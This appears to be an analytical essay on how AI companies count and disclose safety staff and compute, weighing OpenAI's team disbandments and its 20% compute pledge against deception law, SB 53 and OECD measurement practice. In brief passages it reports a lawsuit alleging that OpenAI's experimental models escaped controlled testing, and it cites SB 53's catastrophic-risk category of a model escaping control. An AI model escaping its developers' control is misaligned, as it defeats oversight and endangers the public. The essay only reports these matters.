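A critic could say that nearly half the staff had left, and OpenAI could say that its AGI safety staff was 93% of its former size. Both would be right. To keep the share at 3.9%, though, OpenAI would have needed 66 AGI safety staff, which means hiring 50. (The true shares for August would be slightly higher than the table's, because the company had probably not reached 1,700 yet.)

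A falling share of the whole company isn't necessarily alarming. OpenAI was turning into a large business, and hiring 500 salespeople doesn't make its models more dangerous. Research staff would be a better denominator. If the company had 300 researchers at the start and 400 at the end, AGI safety's share of them would have fallen from 10% to 7% with the 12 hires. That is proportionally a much smaller drop than the fall from 3.9% to 1.6% in its share of the whole company.

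Some of the departures would have happened anyway, because people often leave technology companies. If a fifth of OpenAI's staff left in a typical year, six of the 30 would have gone without any dispute over safety. Nobody has published the turnover of OpenAI's other research teams for the same months, so it isn't clear how unusual the losses were.

A headcount counts everyone equally, regardless of experience or role. With 12 new hires, 43% of the staff would have been newcomers. The people who left included both leaders of the Superalignment team, one of whom was its strongest advocate.

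### Where did the Superalignment team go?

Early reports disagreed about whether the Superalignment team still existed. The Decoder wrote that Schulman would replace Leike as its head, while Kahn reported that OpenAI was disbanding it. Both accounts could be true if Schulman took over the research without keeping the team together. In August, Schulman left OpenAI as well.

OpenAI has not published a list of where the 25 went. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some of those who stayed had joined teams where they were allowed to work on similar projects. This is good evidence that part of the work continued, because Kokotajlo is a critic and would have had reason to say it had stopped. He must also have counted his 16 by the work they did, since none of them could have been on the Superalignment team by August.

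But "some" could mean five people or 20, and the similar projects may differ from the original ones. The team's members had worked on one long-term research plan under leaders who reported on it as a whole. Once they were on different teams, their new managers could continue, shrink or drop each project without changing the number of people OpenAI employed.

### AGI Readiness and Rosie Campbell's testimony

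AGI Readiness was the next team to be broken up. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, told colleagues that he was leaving and that the company would move his team's members to other teams. The economic researchers, who had until recently been part of AGI Readiness, would work under OpenAI's new chief economist. Some of the team's other projects would go to Mission Alignment, a new team that Joshua Achiam was building.

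So OpenAI had a plan for at least part of the work. Brundage wanted more freedom to publish and was not leaving in open protest. He told his colleagues that OpenAI still needed people who cared about its mission, but he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI.

Rosie Campbell, who was on his team, testified about the closure in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, a California news site, Campbell said OpenAI gave members of the disbanded teams the chance to find other jobs in the company. She saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, so she left. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article, adds that about half of her team left rather than take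 another job at OpenAI.

Campbell's testimony shows that a company can offer to reassign everyone on a team and still lose half of them. If the team had 12 members, OpenAI could truthfully say that it had offered to keep all 12, while Campbell could truthfully say that six had left. She did not give the team's size in the reported testimony, so we don't know how many people "about half" was.

Campbell is a strong source on what happened to her own team, but less reliable on Superalignment. Piedmont Exedra reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams, but Superalignment had closed in May. Kahn reported that closure within days, so his date is more reliable. The mistake could be Campbell's or the Piedmont Exedra reporter's, and it doesn't affect her account of why she left.

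Under cross-examination by OpenAI's side, Campbell agreed that OpenAI needed a lot of compute to develop commercial products but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she also acknowledged that significant funding was probably necessary. These answers help OpenAI explain why it became more commercial, but they have little bearing on how many safety staff it lost.

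Two of her other statements count against the view that OpenAI was indifferent to safety. She thought xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach than OpenAI. She had also signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return as chief executive, because she feared that without him OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict did not settle how much the company spends on safety or how many people work on it.

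### Was Mission Alignment a safety team?

Mission Alignment, which was to take over some of AGI Readiness's projects, lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the move. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, a spokesperson called it a routine reorganisation and said the members were doing similar work in other roles, but did not disclose which.

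These seven people may not belong in a count of safety staff. OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand its mission and the impact of AI, which sounds more like communications than research. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, however, says in its headline that the team focused on safe and trustworthy AI development, and quotes a job advertisement for OpenAI's Alignment team, which develops ways to make AI reliably follow human intent. The similar names make the two teams easy to confuse, and a reader who confused them would think that OpenAI had closed its main alignment research group.

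The team's duties may have been broader than OpenAI described, because it was supposed to receive projects from AGI Readiness. If it did receive them, those projects had been reassigned twice by early 2026. Each time, OpenAI could say that the work was continuing, and perhaps some of it was. But if half of the projects survive each move, only a quarter survive two, and nobody outside OpenAI has enough information to work out the real fraction. Achiam left the company in the summer of 2026.

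### Preparedness: disbanded or still there?

The clearest disagreement over what counts as closing a team came in August 2026. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

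News organisations handled the denial differently. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and put the denial at the top. It also pointed out that both sides described much the same arrangement, in which senior staff on different teams were now responsible for different risks. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

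Much of this dispute is over whether a "team" needs one leader whose job is to assess catastrophic risk as a whole. OpenAI no longer had such a leader after Scandinaro moved to research on self-improving AI, but it still had several specialists reporting to the same head of safety. The number of specialists could be the same whether or not they count as a team, and TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

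Splitting up safety work can improve it. TNW gives the example of a central risk team whose warnings people file away and forget, because the team is too far from the engineers building the models. Specialists who work beside those engineers may find problems earlier. But then no single team sees all the risks together or clearly owns the decision to stop a launch.

Some evidence suggests that the function survived. In early August, after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company considered critical, so someone was still running the tests and acting on the results. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, so this doesn't show that the new structure worked as well as the old one.

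The number of safety teams OpenAI has closed also depends on the classification. TNW lists three: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Preparedness. Leaving out Preparedness, as OpenAI would, makes it two, and adding Mission Alignment to TNW's list makes it four.

### What "integrated" can mean

A company that closes a safety team can say it has integrated safety across the organisation. A hypothetical company closes a team of 25 and moves all its members to other teams. Six months later, ten of them do the same kind of safety research full time, eight spend half their time on it, four have switched to product work and three have left.

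| What is counted | People | Share of the original 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the safety team | 0 | 0% |
| Former members still at the company | 22 | 88% |
| Former members doing any safety research | 18 | 72% |
| Full-time equivalents on safety research | 14 | 56% |

A newspaper could report that the company had disbanded its safety team, and the company could answer that 88% of the team was still there. The last row is the most informative, but it requires knowing how people spend their time. Few researchers keep timesheets, so this is harder to establish than team membership, which most companies record accurately.

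Part-time safety work is also easier to cut unnoticed than a dedicated team. If a product deadline reduces the eight part-timers' safety work from half their week to a quarter, the company loses the equivalent of two full-time researchers but still has 18 people doing safety research.

A merger can make the safety staff look larger. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. If a combined organisation like this had 450 people doing other research and 50 doing safety work, the company could accurately advertise "500 people in research and safety", but readers couldn't tell from that how many worked on safety.

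### A list of departures is not a headcount

OpenAI lost several leaders of its safety work in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Achiam. David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI also dismissed safety researchers that autumn for what it called a "breach of trust". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that the firings would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

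This is strong evidence of turmoil among the people in charge of safety, but, like Kokotajlo's estimate, it leaves out new hires. Executives were also leaving other parts of the company. Business Insider counted 12 who had left by August, including the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. His complaint suggests comparing the number of safety staff with their workload, because a team can grow and still fall behind if its work grows faster. A company that went from 40 people checking four launches a year to 60 people checking 12 would have five people per launch instead of ten.

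### Google DeepMind's growing team

Google DeepMind has published growth rates for its main team working on catastrophic risks from AI. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, from August 2024, the team reported that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Together these mean that it had nearly doubled in about 20 months:

*1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90*

The announcement gave no headcount, so a reader asked for one in the comments. The person who replied said that "anywhere between 30 and 50 is defensible", depending on where one draws the boundaries. They had calculated the growth rates using one "specific but arbitrary" boundary and expected others to give similar results. Even the figure of 50 left out people working on present-day safety.

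At those rates, if the team had 30 people in August 2024, it had about 16 at the start of 2023 and added 14. If it had 50, it started with about 26 and added 24. A company also has to use the same definition each year, because switching from the narrow one to the broad one could let it report 67% growth, from 30 to 50, without hiring anyone.

These figures can't be compared directly with Kokotajlo's, though they are from the same month, so they don't show that Google DeepMind had two or three times as many AGI safety researchers as OpenAI. Google DeepMind's range includes recent hires, whom Kokotajlo's 16 leaves out. It also includes people who tested models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had given that job to its Preparedness team, and it isn't clear whether Kokotajlo counted anyone on that team.

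Google DeepMind reported growth in its safety team in the same year that OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers. The DeepMind team didn't disclose that the line it drew around who counts was arbitrary until someone asked, but it then answered candidly, which makes its growth claim more credible.

Neither company appears to have published a comparable headcount for 2026. Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe two years of the Google DeepMind team's research in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, but don't give the team's size. They also advertise several openings across all the team's areas in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*. The openings suggest that the team meant to grow, although some could be to replace people who had left.

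A count of this one team would now miss much of Google DeepMind's safety work. In 2024 the team did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models. By 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, that work had expanded substantially and was spread across "a huge number of teams". When OpenAI spread responsibility in a similar way, newspapers described it as the end of a team. But Google DeepMind kept its central team, which has since published new versions of the framework and risk assessments based on it, so outsiders can see that at least part of the work continued.

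The team's work has changed too. It used to avoid the alignment problems of Gemini, Google's current family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to the next important ones for solutions to carry over, and some of the team's researchers work closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into the product. Someone who counted only people doing long-term research, as Kokotajlo seems to have done at OpenAI, might exclude those researchers even though they never left the team.

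## When is a true statement about safety resources still misleading?

Suppose a company has 1,000 research chips and announces that 10% of its research compute goes to safety. If 40 chips run only safety research and 60 run work that makes models both safer and more capable, a critic could put the share at 4%. Both sides are being honest, but neither has defined "safety", and the dispute ends once both state what they counted.

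If safety research used 100 chips only in the week the company measured, and the company knew the yearly average was 30, the announced 10% is a half-truth. It is true of that week, but readers who take it for the usual share will believe something false, which the company could have prevented with one more sentence. If the company's records show that safety research used only 20 chips that week, even under the broadest definition of safety, the announcement is false.

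A company that counts mixed work as safety may not realise at first that its readers don't, and at that point the difference is an honest disagreement. If the company finds out and keeps repeating the percentage without saying what it includes, the same claim becomes a half-truth, because the company is now relying on its readers' mistake.

### How true words carry a false message

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the listener needs. They infer from this things the speaker never said, which Grice called conversational implicatures. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, gives the example of a stranger who asks a local the way to a restaurant and gets accurate directions, but isn't told that the restaurant is closed. The stranger concludes that it is open, because directions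 to a closed restaurant would be no use.

Someone who reads that a company gives safety "20% of the computing resources" likewise assumes this means the current total, because a cooperative speaker who meant 20% of an old, much smaller total would say so. A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding information, and here the six words "we had secured by July 2023" would be enough.

Langevoort acknowledges that a sensible buyer might doubt that a seller is cooperating, suspect it of hiding something, and ask. He answers that the burden should fall on the speaker when listeners have grounds for trust, and especially when they have no practical way to check that they have heard everything. Claims about safety compute clearly meet the second condition, but they meet the first less well because AI companies compete for staff and customers and benefit from looking careful.

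### Is misleading better than lying?

Langevoort cites psychological research in which people found half-truths less blameworthy than outright lies and felt less guilty telling them because the words were "technically true".

The philosopher Jennifer Saul challenged this view in 2012. In one of her examples, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a deadly peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, he truthfully answers that he didn't. George seems to have behaved no better than if he had lied and told her the meal was safe. Saul concluded that misleading someone is generally no better than lying, except in special settings such as courtrooms. But the choice between them can still reveal something about a person's character.

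Saul has critics on both sides. Sam Berstler (2019) defends the traditional view that lying is worse than misleading, arguing that language only works because people mostly say true things. Liars take unfair advantage of this practice while everyone else maintains it, but people who mislead still keep to it. Clea Rees (2014) argues that misleading is usually worse than lying because it exploits more trust. Frieda has to work out the false conclusion herself, which she does only because she assumes George is being helpful.

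Literally true wording about compute can help readers see the limits of a claim. Mowshowitz noticed within days that "secured to date" limited the July 2023 pledge, and he could not have done that if OpenAI had left the phrase out. But this protects only careful readers. Accurate wording would not help a researcher who had turned down another job because they misunderstood the 20%.

### Judging the whole advertisement

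American law often treats misleading statements like false ones, but each rule covers only certain speakers and subjects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do about a product.

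The Commission looks at the overall impression, or "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", so an advertiser can deceive people by leaving something out even if everything in the advertisement is true. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is responsible for the false one. Accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. But a seller is not responsible for a few people's unreasonable misunderstandings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

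OpenAI's July 2023 announcement has a similar problem, because only the body text makes clear that not all of the compute was for the new team. In OpenAI's favour, the FTC judges a message aimed at experts by what experts know, and AI researchers could be expected to read past the subtitle. Some people who followed AI safety professionally still misread it.

The FTC would have more trouble showing that the pledge was material. Few people choose a chatbot because of how much its maker spends on aligning future superintelligence. The FTC presumes that information about a product's safety matters to buyers, but the pledge was about research on systems that didn't exist yet.

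### Half-truths and opinions in securities law

Investors are much better protected against half-truths than against silence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In its offering documents, the company didn't discuss a rule, adopted by a United Nations agency, that would sharply limit sulphur in shipping fuel. Its share price later fell 41% when it announced that customers were renting less storage.

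The Supreme Court held unanimously that under Rule 10b-5(b), a federal ban on misleading statements in securities trading, investors can sue over a half-truth but not a "pure omission." A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical information. Courthouse News quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's comparison to a child who eats a whole cake. Not telling his parents is a pure omission, and telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

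Under this distinction, a company that publishes nothing about its safety compute has made a pure omission, while one that publishes only its best week of the year has told a half-truth. The line is not always clear, and Langevoort argues that Macquarie's filing was itself a half-truth, because the company was supposed to list every significant threat it knew about and readers would assume the list was complete.

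The Court addressed statements of opinion in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company omits facts that undermine it, such as that nobody consulted a lawyer or that its lawyers advised the opposite. But a company doesn't have to disclose that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues had none.

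Anthropic estimated that 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research, so readers can expect that someone measured the compute and classified the projects. The estimate would be misleading if most of seven reviewers had objected to the classification and Anthropic had not disclosed this, but not just because one of them would have arrived at 9%.

Precise figures also suggest more careful work. In the Court's example, it sounds as if someone has counted the televisions when a chief executive says she believes the company has 1.3 million in its warehouse, but not when she says she believes it has enough to meet demand.

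### Vague promises

Some claims are too vague or exaggerated to create legal liability. The FTC generally ignores "puffing", exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, but it refused to excuse a company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle". In Omnicare, the Court contrasted puffery with claims specific enough to check.

Greg Brockman's remark that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" is probably puffery, because no record could prove it wrong. A pledge of 20% of compute is specific enough not to be puffery. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, because naming a figure carries a legal risk that competitors avoid by saying they care deeply about safety.

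Breaking a promise doesn't show that it was dishonest when the company made it, but a promise normally implies that the company means to keep it and has some idea how. The FTC applies a version of this principle to "bait and switch" advertising, in which a shop offers a product it doesn't intend to sell. So the most damaging evidence about the July 2023 pledge may be Mira Murati's reported comment that it had never been realistic. If OpenAI's leaders already thought so when they announced the pledge, it was misleading, whatever they did with the chips afterwards.

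### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bans frontier developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it (quoted in the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). Frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025).

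The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) describes a man who owed a failed bank $219,000 but told federal officials he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of one of his three loans. The Supreme Court held that a law against "any false statement" doesn't cover statements that are misleading but true. A company that disclosed only its flattering safety figures could use the same defence under a law like that, but not under SB 53, which also covers misleading statements.

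However, the law's subject is narrow. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

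A false figure for compute used for research on aligning superintelligence would probably count as a false statement about catastrophic risk, because that research is meant to keep AI under control, but a false figure for filtering hate speech would not. "Safety efforts across the entire company" covers both kinds of work, so a company could argue that the figure wasn't mainly about catastrophic risk.

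SB 53 also exempts statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exemption by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Good faith alone is not enough, because the statement must also be reasonable. A company that counted mixed work as safety and explained its method should be exempt, but one that knew its readers were misunderstanding the figure would have more trouble showing that repeating it was reasonable.

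The rules also treat honest mistakes differently:

| Rule | Statements covered | Is an honest mistake a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC policy on deception | Sellers' claims to consumers | No |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Statements connected with buying or selling securities | Yes, unless the speaker was reckless |
| Section 11, the law in Omnicare | Filings to sell securities to the public | Not for the company selling them |
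| SB 53 | AI developers' claims about catastrophic risk | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |

Section 11 would cover a safety percentage in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, if the company included one.

California has also sued OpenAI over misleading statements about safety, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that the models had escaped. An assurance about specific safeguards is easier to compare with events than a claim about resources.

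### Three sentences, one standard

None of these laws covers every speaker in the disputes over OpenAI, since newspapers and former employees are not frontier developers and do not sell ChatGPT. But it is fair to hold critics to the same basic standard as companies. The overall impression they give should be true, and they should have good grounds for it.

In a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduces, Sam Altman wrote "as we said last july" to introduce a commitment of "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". This misstates the purpose of the July commitment, which was superintelligence alignment.

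If Altman meant the 2023 total, the amount he gave is a half-truth because he left out the date. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that OpenAI would allocate "up to 20% of its computing resources", which omitted the 2023 total and turned a minimum into a maximum. Altman's best defence is that he was writing a short post and simplified in good faith. But Jason Kwon's letter, dated the day before, included the words "we had secured", so someone at OpenAI knew they mattered.

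**"OpenAI never delivered 20% of its compute."** This is close to the headline of Kahn's report, and it is probably true, since there is no evidence that OpenAI ever gave a fifth of its compute to superintelligence alignment. But it implies that OpenAI had promised a fifth of all its compute and that the time to provide it had run out, neither of which was true when the report appeared in May 2024. A photo caption repeated the first mistake by describing a commitment of 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources". Kahn mentioned the July 2023 total in the article, but readers can't be expected to look past Fortune's headline any more than past OpenAI's subtitle.

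Kahn's headline misled readers about the promise roughly as much as Altman's post did, but Altman had far less excuse. The headline attributed its claim to sources, and Kahn had asked OpenAI for its side and got no answer. In Omnicare, the Court expected more from a speaker with special knowledge that the audience lacked, as OpenAI had here. A more accurate headline would have said that OpenAI's Superalignment team got far less than 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023.

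"Nearly half the safety staff left" shortens Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 14 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff had gone. Without "AGI", "safety staff" could also include the people who made existing products safe. Under that definition, the loss was closer to 11% and the statement is false. Someone who thinks only AGI safety is real safety work could say it honestly, but not after learning that the audience uses a broader definition.

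Adding "AGI" fixes the definition, but the claim is still misleading. Most readers would assume the number of people working on AGI safety had nearly halved, when the estimate didn't count new hires. They might also assume the figure came from a staff list rather than from a former employee. It would be more accurate to say "A former employee estimates that 14 of about 30 AGI safety staff left, not counting replacements", but that is longer and much less memorable.

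### Who should clear up an ambiguous promise?

Critics of OpenAI argue that a company that drafts an ambiguous promise should explain it once it knows that people are misreading it. The company chose the words, knows what it meant, and can easily correct the misreading. Jan Leike clarified OpenAI's pledge in a few sentences when interviewers asked him in 2023. A public pledge isn't a contract with everyone who reads it, but American courts apply similar reasoning to contracts. If one side knows that the other understands a term differently and says nothing, courts usually adopt the other side's meaning.

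OpenAI knew about the misreading by July 2024 at the latest. The five senators repeated it in the first question of their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), from Senator Schatz's office, and Kwon answered without correcting them.

Silence is harder to defend after a direct question. Langevoort describes an 1817 Supreme Court case about a merchant named Organ, who bought tobacco after learning that the War of 1812 had ended, which would raise the price. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no general duty to share the news. But the seller had asked Organ whether there was any news, and Organ had said nothing. Marshall sent that part of the case back to the lower court to decide whether Organ had deceived the seller.

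OpenAI's defenders could reply that research plans need flexibility. In July 2023 nobody knew which alignment methods would work, when they would be ready for large experiments, or which team would run them. A fixed timetable might have made OpenAI waste compute on methods that weren't ready. This is a good reason not to promise a set amount of compute each year or reserve all of it for one team.

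But it doesn't justify being vague about the total. Later research could not change how much compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023. OpenAI could have said, "This is a fifth of what we have now, and we'll decide when to use it as the research develops," and been just as free to change its plans. In Omnicare, the Court suggested that companies worried about being sued over their opinions could do much the same, by explaining the basis for an opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

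No company can correct every mistake about its promises, but a duty to correct one makes sense when many reasonable people share it, the company knows about it, and it affects something those people care about. Critics should have the same duty. A newspaper that learns its headline has led readers to believe, wrongly, that OpenAI missed a deadline should change the headline.

A stricter duty might also lead companies to say less. One commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* worried that the ban on misleading statements would encourage AI companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The Supreme Court dismissed a similar objection in Omnicare, partly because companies that want to sell shares have strong reasons to keep talking to investors. That reasoning is weaker for safety compute, because companies can sell shares and chatbots without publishing the percentage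 of compute they devote to safety. Still, few companies would abandon a pledge just because they had to say which total they meant, since OpenAI could have clarified that part of its promise in six words.

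## Which precise questions would settle these disputes?

OpenAI could have added six words to its July 2023 pledge to make clear which total it meant, but finding out what the company did with the compute would still require questions about amounts, dates and teams. OpenAI could answer most of them from its own records.

Government statisticians have a similar problem. They want to know how much research companies and universities do, but the people they ask have different ideas of what counts as research. In 1963 experts from several countries met in Frascati, Italy, to agree on common rules. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) is the seventh edition of those rules, and statistical offices around the world now use them. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

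According to the manual, a country can add up its research spending by asking the organisations that pay for research or the ones that carry it out, and the two totals will probably differ. A government might count most of a contract to develop and build an aircraft as research, while the contractor counts only part of it. A funder might also record a payment a year before the work happens. The OECD recommends reporting the difference and its causes, and warns that a difference doesn't necessarily mean anyone measured badly.

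In a dispute over safety compute, the company is like the funder and the safety team is like the organisation doing the research. It is more useful to ask both for their totals, and then what explains the gap, than to ask which of them is lying.

The OECD also advises that a question should mean the same thing to the asker and the respondent, and should list what to include and what to leave out. Statisticians should test it on a few respondents before using it. The disputes so far have shown that "How much of your compute goes to AI safety?" means different things to different people and doesn't specify what to count.

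### Questions about the July 2023 pledge

| Question | Record that would answer it | What the answer would decide |
|---|---|---|
| How many GPU-hours did the 20% come to, as of what date, and which contracts and orders did OpenAI include? | Contracts and orders in force on 5 July 2023, and the calculation behind the announcement | A number would fix how much OpenAI owes. If nobody calculated one, OpenAI made the pledge without knowing what it would cost. |
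| What schedule did OpenAI approve, when, and who approved it? | Dated budget plans and minutes of leadership meetings | A schedule from 2023 with most of the compute in the fourth year would excuse low use in the first. If OpenAI wrote it after the complaints of May 2024, it would look like an excuse. An even schedule would mean OpenAI fell behind early, unless other teams made up the difference. |
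| How many GPU-hours did OpenAI allocate to superintelligence alignment in each quarter up to July 2027, and how many did its teams use? | Quarterly budgets and cluster usage logs | Low allocations would point to a decision by OpenAI's leaders. High allocations with low use would point to a lack of suitable experiments or trouble running them. The total used by July 2027 would show whether OpenAI kept the pledge. |
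| Which teams used the compute, and on which projects? | A list of projects with their owners, purposes and GPU-hours | If other teams did a lot of superintelligence alignment, OpenAI may have been on track even though the Superalignment team was short of compute. If the list is mostly product work, OpenAI's claim depends on a broader definition than the one it announced. |
| How much compute did the Superalignment team request, how much did OpenAI refuse, and how often did it refuse other teams? | Requests for flex compute, with the replies and reasons | A refusal rate well above other teams' would suggest that OpenAI gave the team's work a low priority. A similar rate would suggest a general shortage. |

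The first question is in GPU-hours because a percentage doesn't specify a period of time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. A fifth of those would supply about 180 million GPU-hours in one year or 720 million in four, and OpenAI could call either amount 20%.

Dean and Larsen want AI companies to keep a log that would answer much of the third and fourth questions. For each research job, it would record the owner, the type of chip, the GPU-hours, the time window, and the code and datasets. It would also link the job to any other jobs or AI agents it started. Without those links, an agent working for a safety researcher could launch 50 experiments and nobody could easily tell which project they belonged to.

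A log of jobs can't show what compute a team was refused, because a refused job never runs. Those refusals are recorded in budget files and in messages between researchers and managers. Even those records would understate a shortage if the team stopped asking after its first few refusals.

Jan Leike expected that in superalignment research, one team would develop a method and another would run it at scale. A company that works this way also needs a rule for which team reports the compute. Otherwise, a run of 10 million GPU-hours could be counted twice if both teams report it, or not at all if each assumes the other will. When research passes between organisations, the OECD's rule is that whoever carries out a project reports it and, where possible, names the original source of the money. OpenAI could similarly have the team that ran the job report the GPU-hours and name the team that asked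 for it.

OpenAI also needs to report its plans separately from its results. As of December 2026, it can report what its teams have used so far, but for the first half of 2027 it can only give a budget. The OECD recommends collecting budgeted spending for the coming year, but cautions that these figures show only what companies expect and that actual spending may be very different. If OpenAI added 5 million GPU-hours used to 75 million planned and reported "80 million committed", critics couldn't tell that only 5 million had been used.

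### Questions about a published percentage

| Question | Record that would answer it | What the answer would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which projects did the company count as safety? | Project list and classification rules | Whether critics would count the same projects |
| What total did it divide by, and how did it convert different chips to one unit? | Breakdown of all compute, and the conversion ratios | Whether the share is of research or of everything, and whether slow chips inflate it |
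| Which dates does the figure cover, and when did the company choose them? | Usage logs for the surrounding months, and the date of the decision | Whether the period was typical, and whether anyone could have picked it for its result |
| How much compute went to work that improves both safety and capabilities? | The same project list, with mixed work in its own category | How far the share could move under another reasonable definition |
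| Has the definition changed since the last figure? | Old and new rules, and the latest figure calculated under both | Whether a rise or fall is real |

Suppose a company reports that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one year and 9% in the next. If it began counting mixed projects as safety in the second year, and those projects used 4% of its research compute, the second figure would have been 5% under the old definition. The company could announce that its safety share had grown by half, although under the old definition it had shrunk.

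Mixed work is harder to classify. The OECD sorts research into basic, applied and developmental mainly by the expected use of the results, and recommends doing this project by project. An AI company could do something similar by recording each project's purpose before the first job runs. It could then leave its old figures unchanged if a product team later adopted the method. But researchers can describe almost any project as safety work beforehand, which is a good reason for Dean and Larsen to look at a project's effects instead.

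They also suggest a way for readers to check the classification. With each disclosure, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for projects that used more compute. If a fifth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities projects, about six of the 30 descriptions should be of such projects, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.1%. If the misclassified projects used only a twentieth of the compute, that chance would rise to about 21%. A vague description could also hide a sampled project's real purpose.

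The same list should show where research ends and routine operation begins. In the OECD's example, work on a military aircraft stops being research once it becomes routine preparation for production, but fixing a problem found in trials counts as research again if it needs new development. By analogy, running a misuse monitor every day would not be safety research, but finding out why it missed an attack would be. A company that used 1,000 chips for its monitor, including 20 to study the monitor's mistakes, would report 20 chips of research and could list the other 980 separately.

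### Questions about a headcount

| Question | Record that would answer it | What the answer would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Which function does the count cover, and what work does it leave out? | A written definition with examples | Whether both sides are counting the same people |
| How many people performed that function on each of two dates? | Staff lists for both dates | Whether the group grew or shrank |
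| How many people left, joined, or transferred in or out between those dates? | Personnel records | Whether the change came from departures, hiring or reorganisation |
| What share of their time did they spend on it? | Time surveys or records of their work | Whether people on other teams still do substantial safety work |

The transfers are easy to forget. Suppose a company has 40 alignment researchers in January. Over the year, ten leave the company, six join from outside, eight move to product teams and four transfer in from other teams. By December there are 32. If the company reported only the leavers and the new hires, readers would conclude there were 36.

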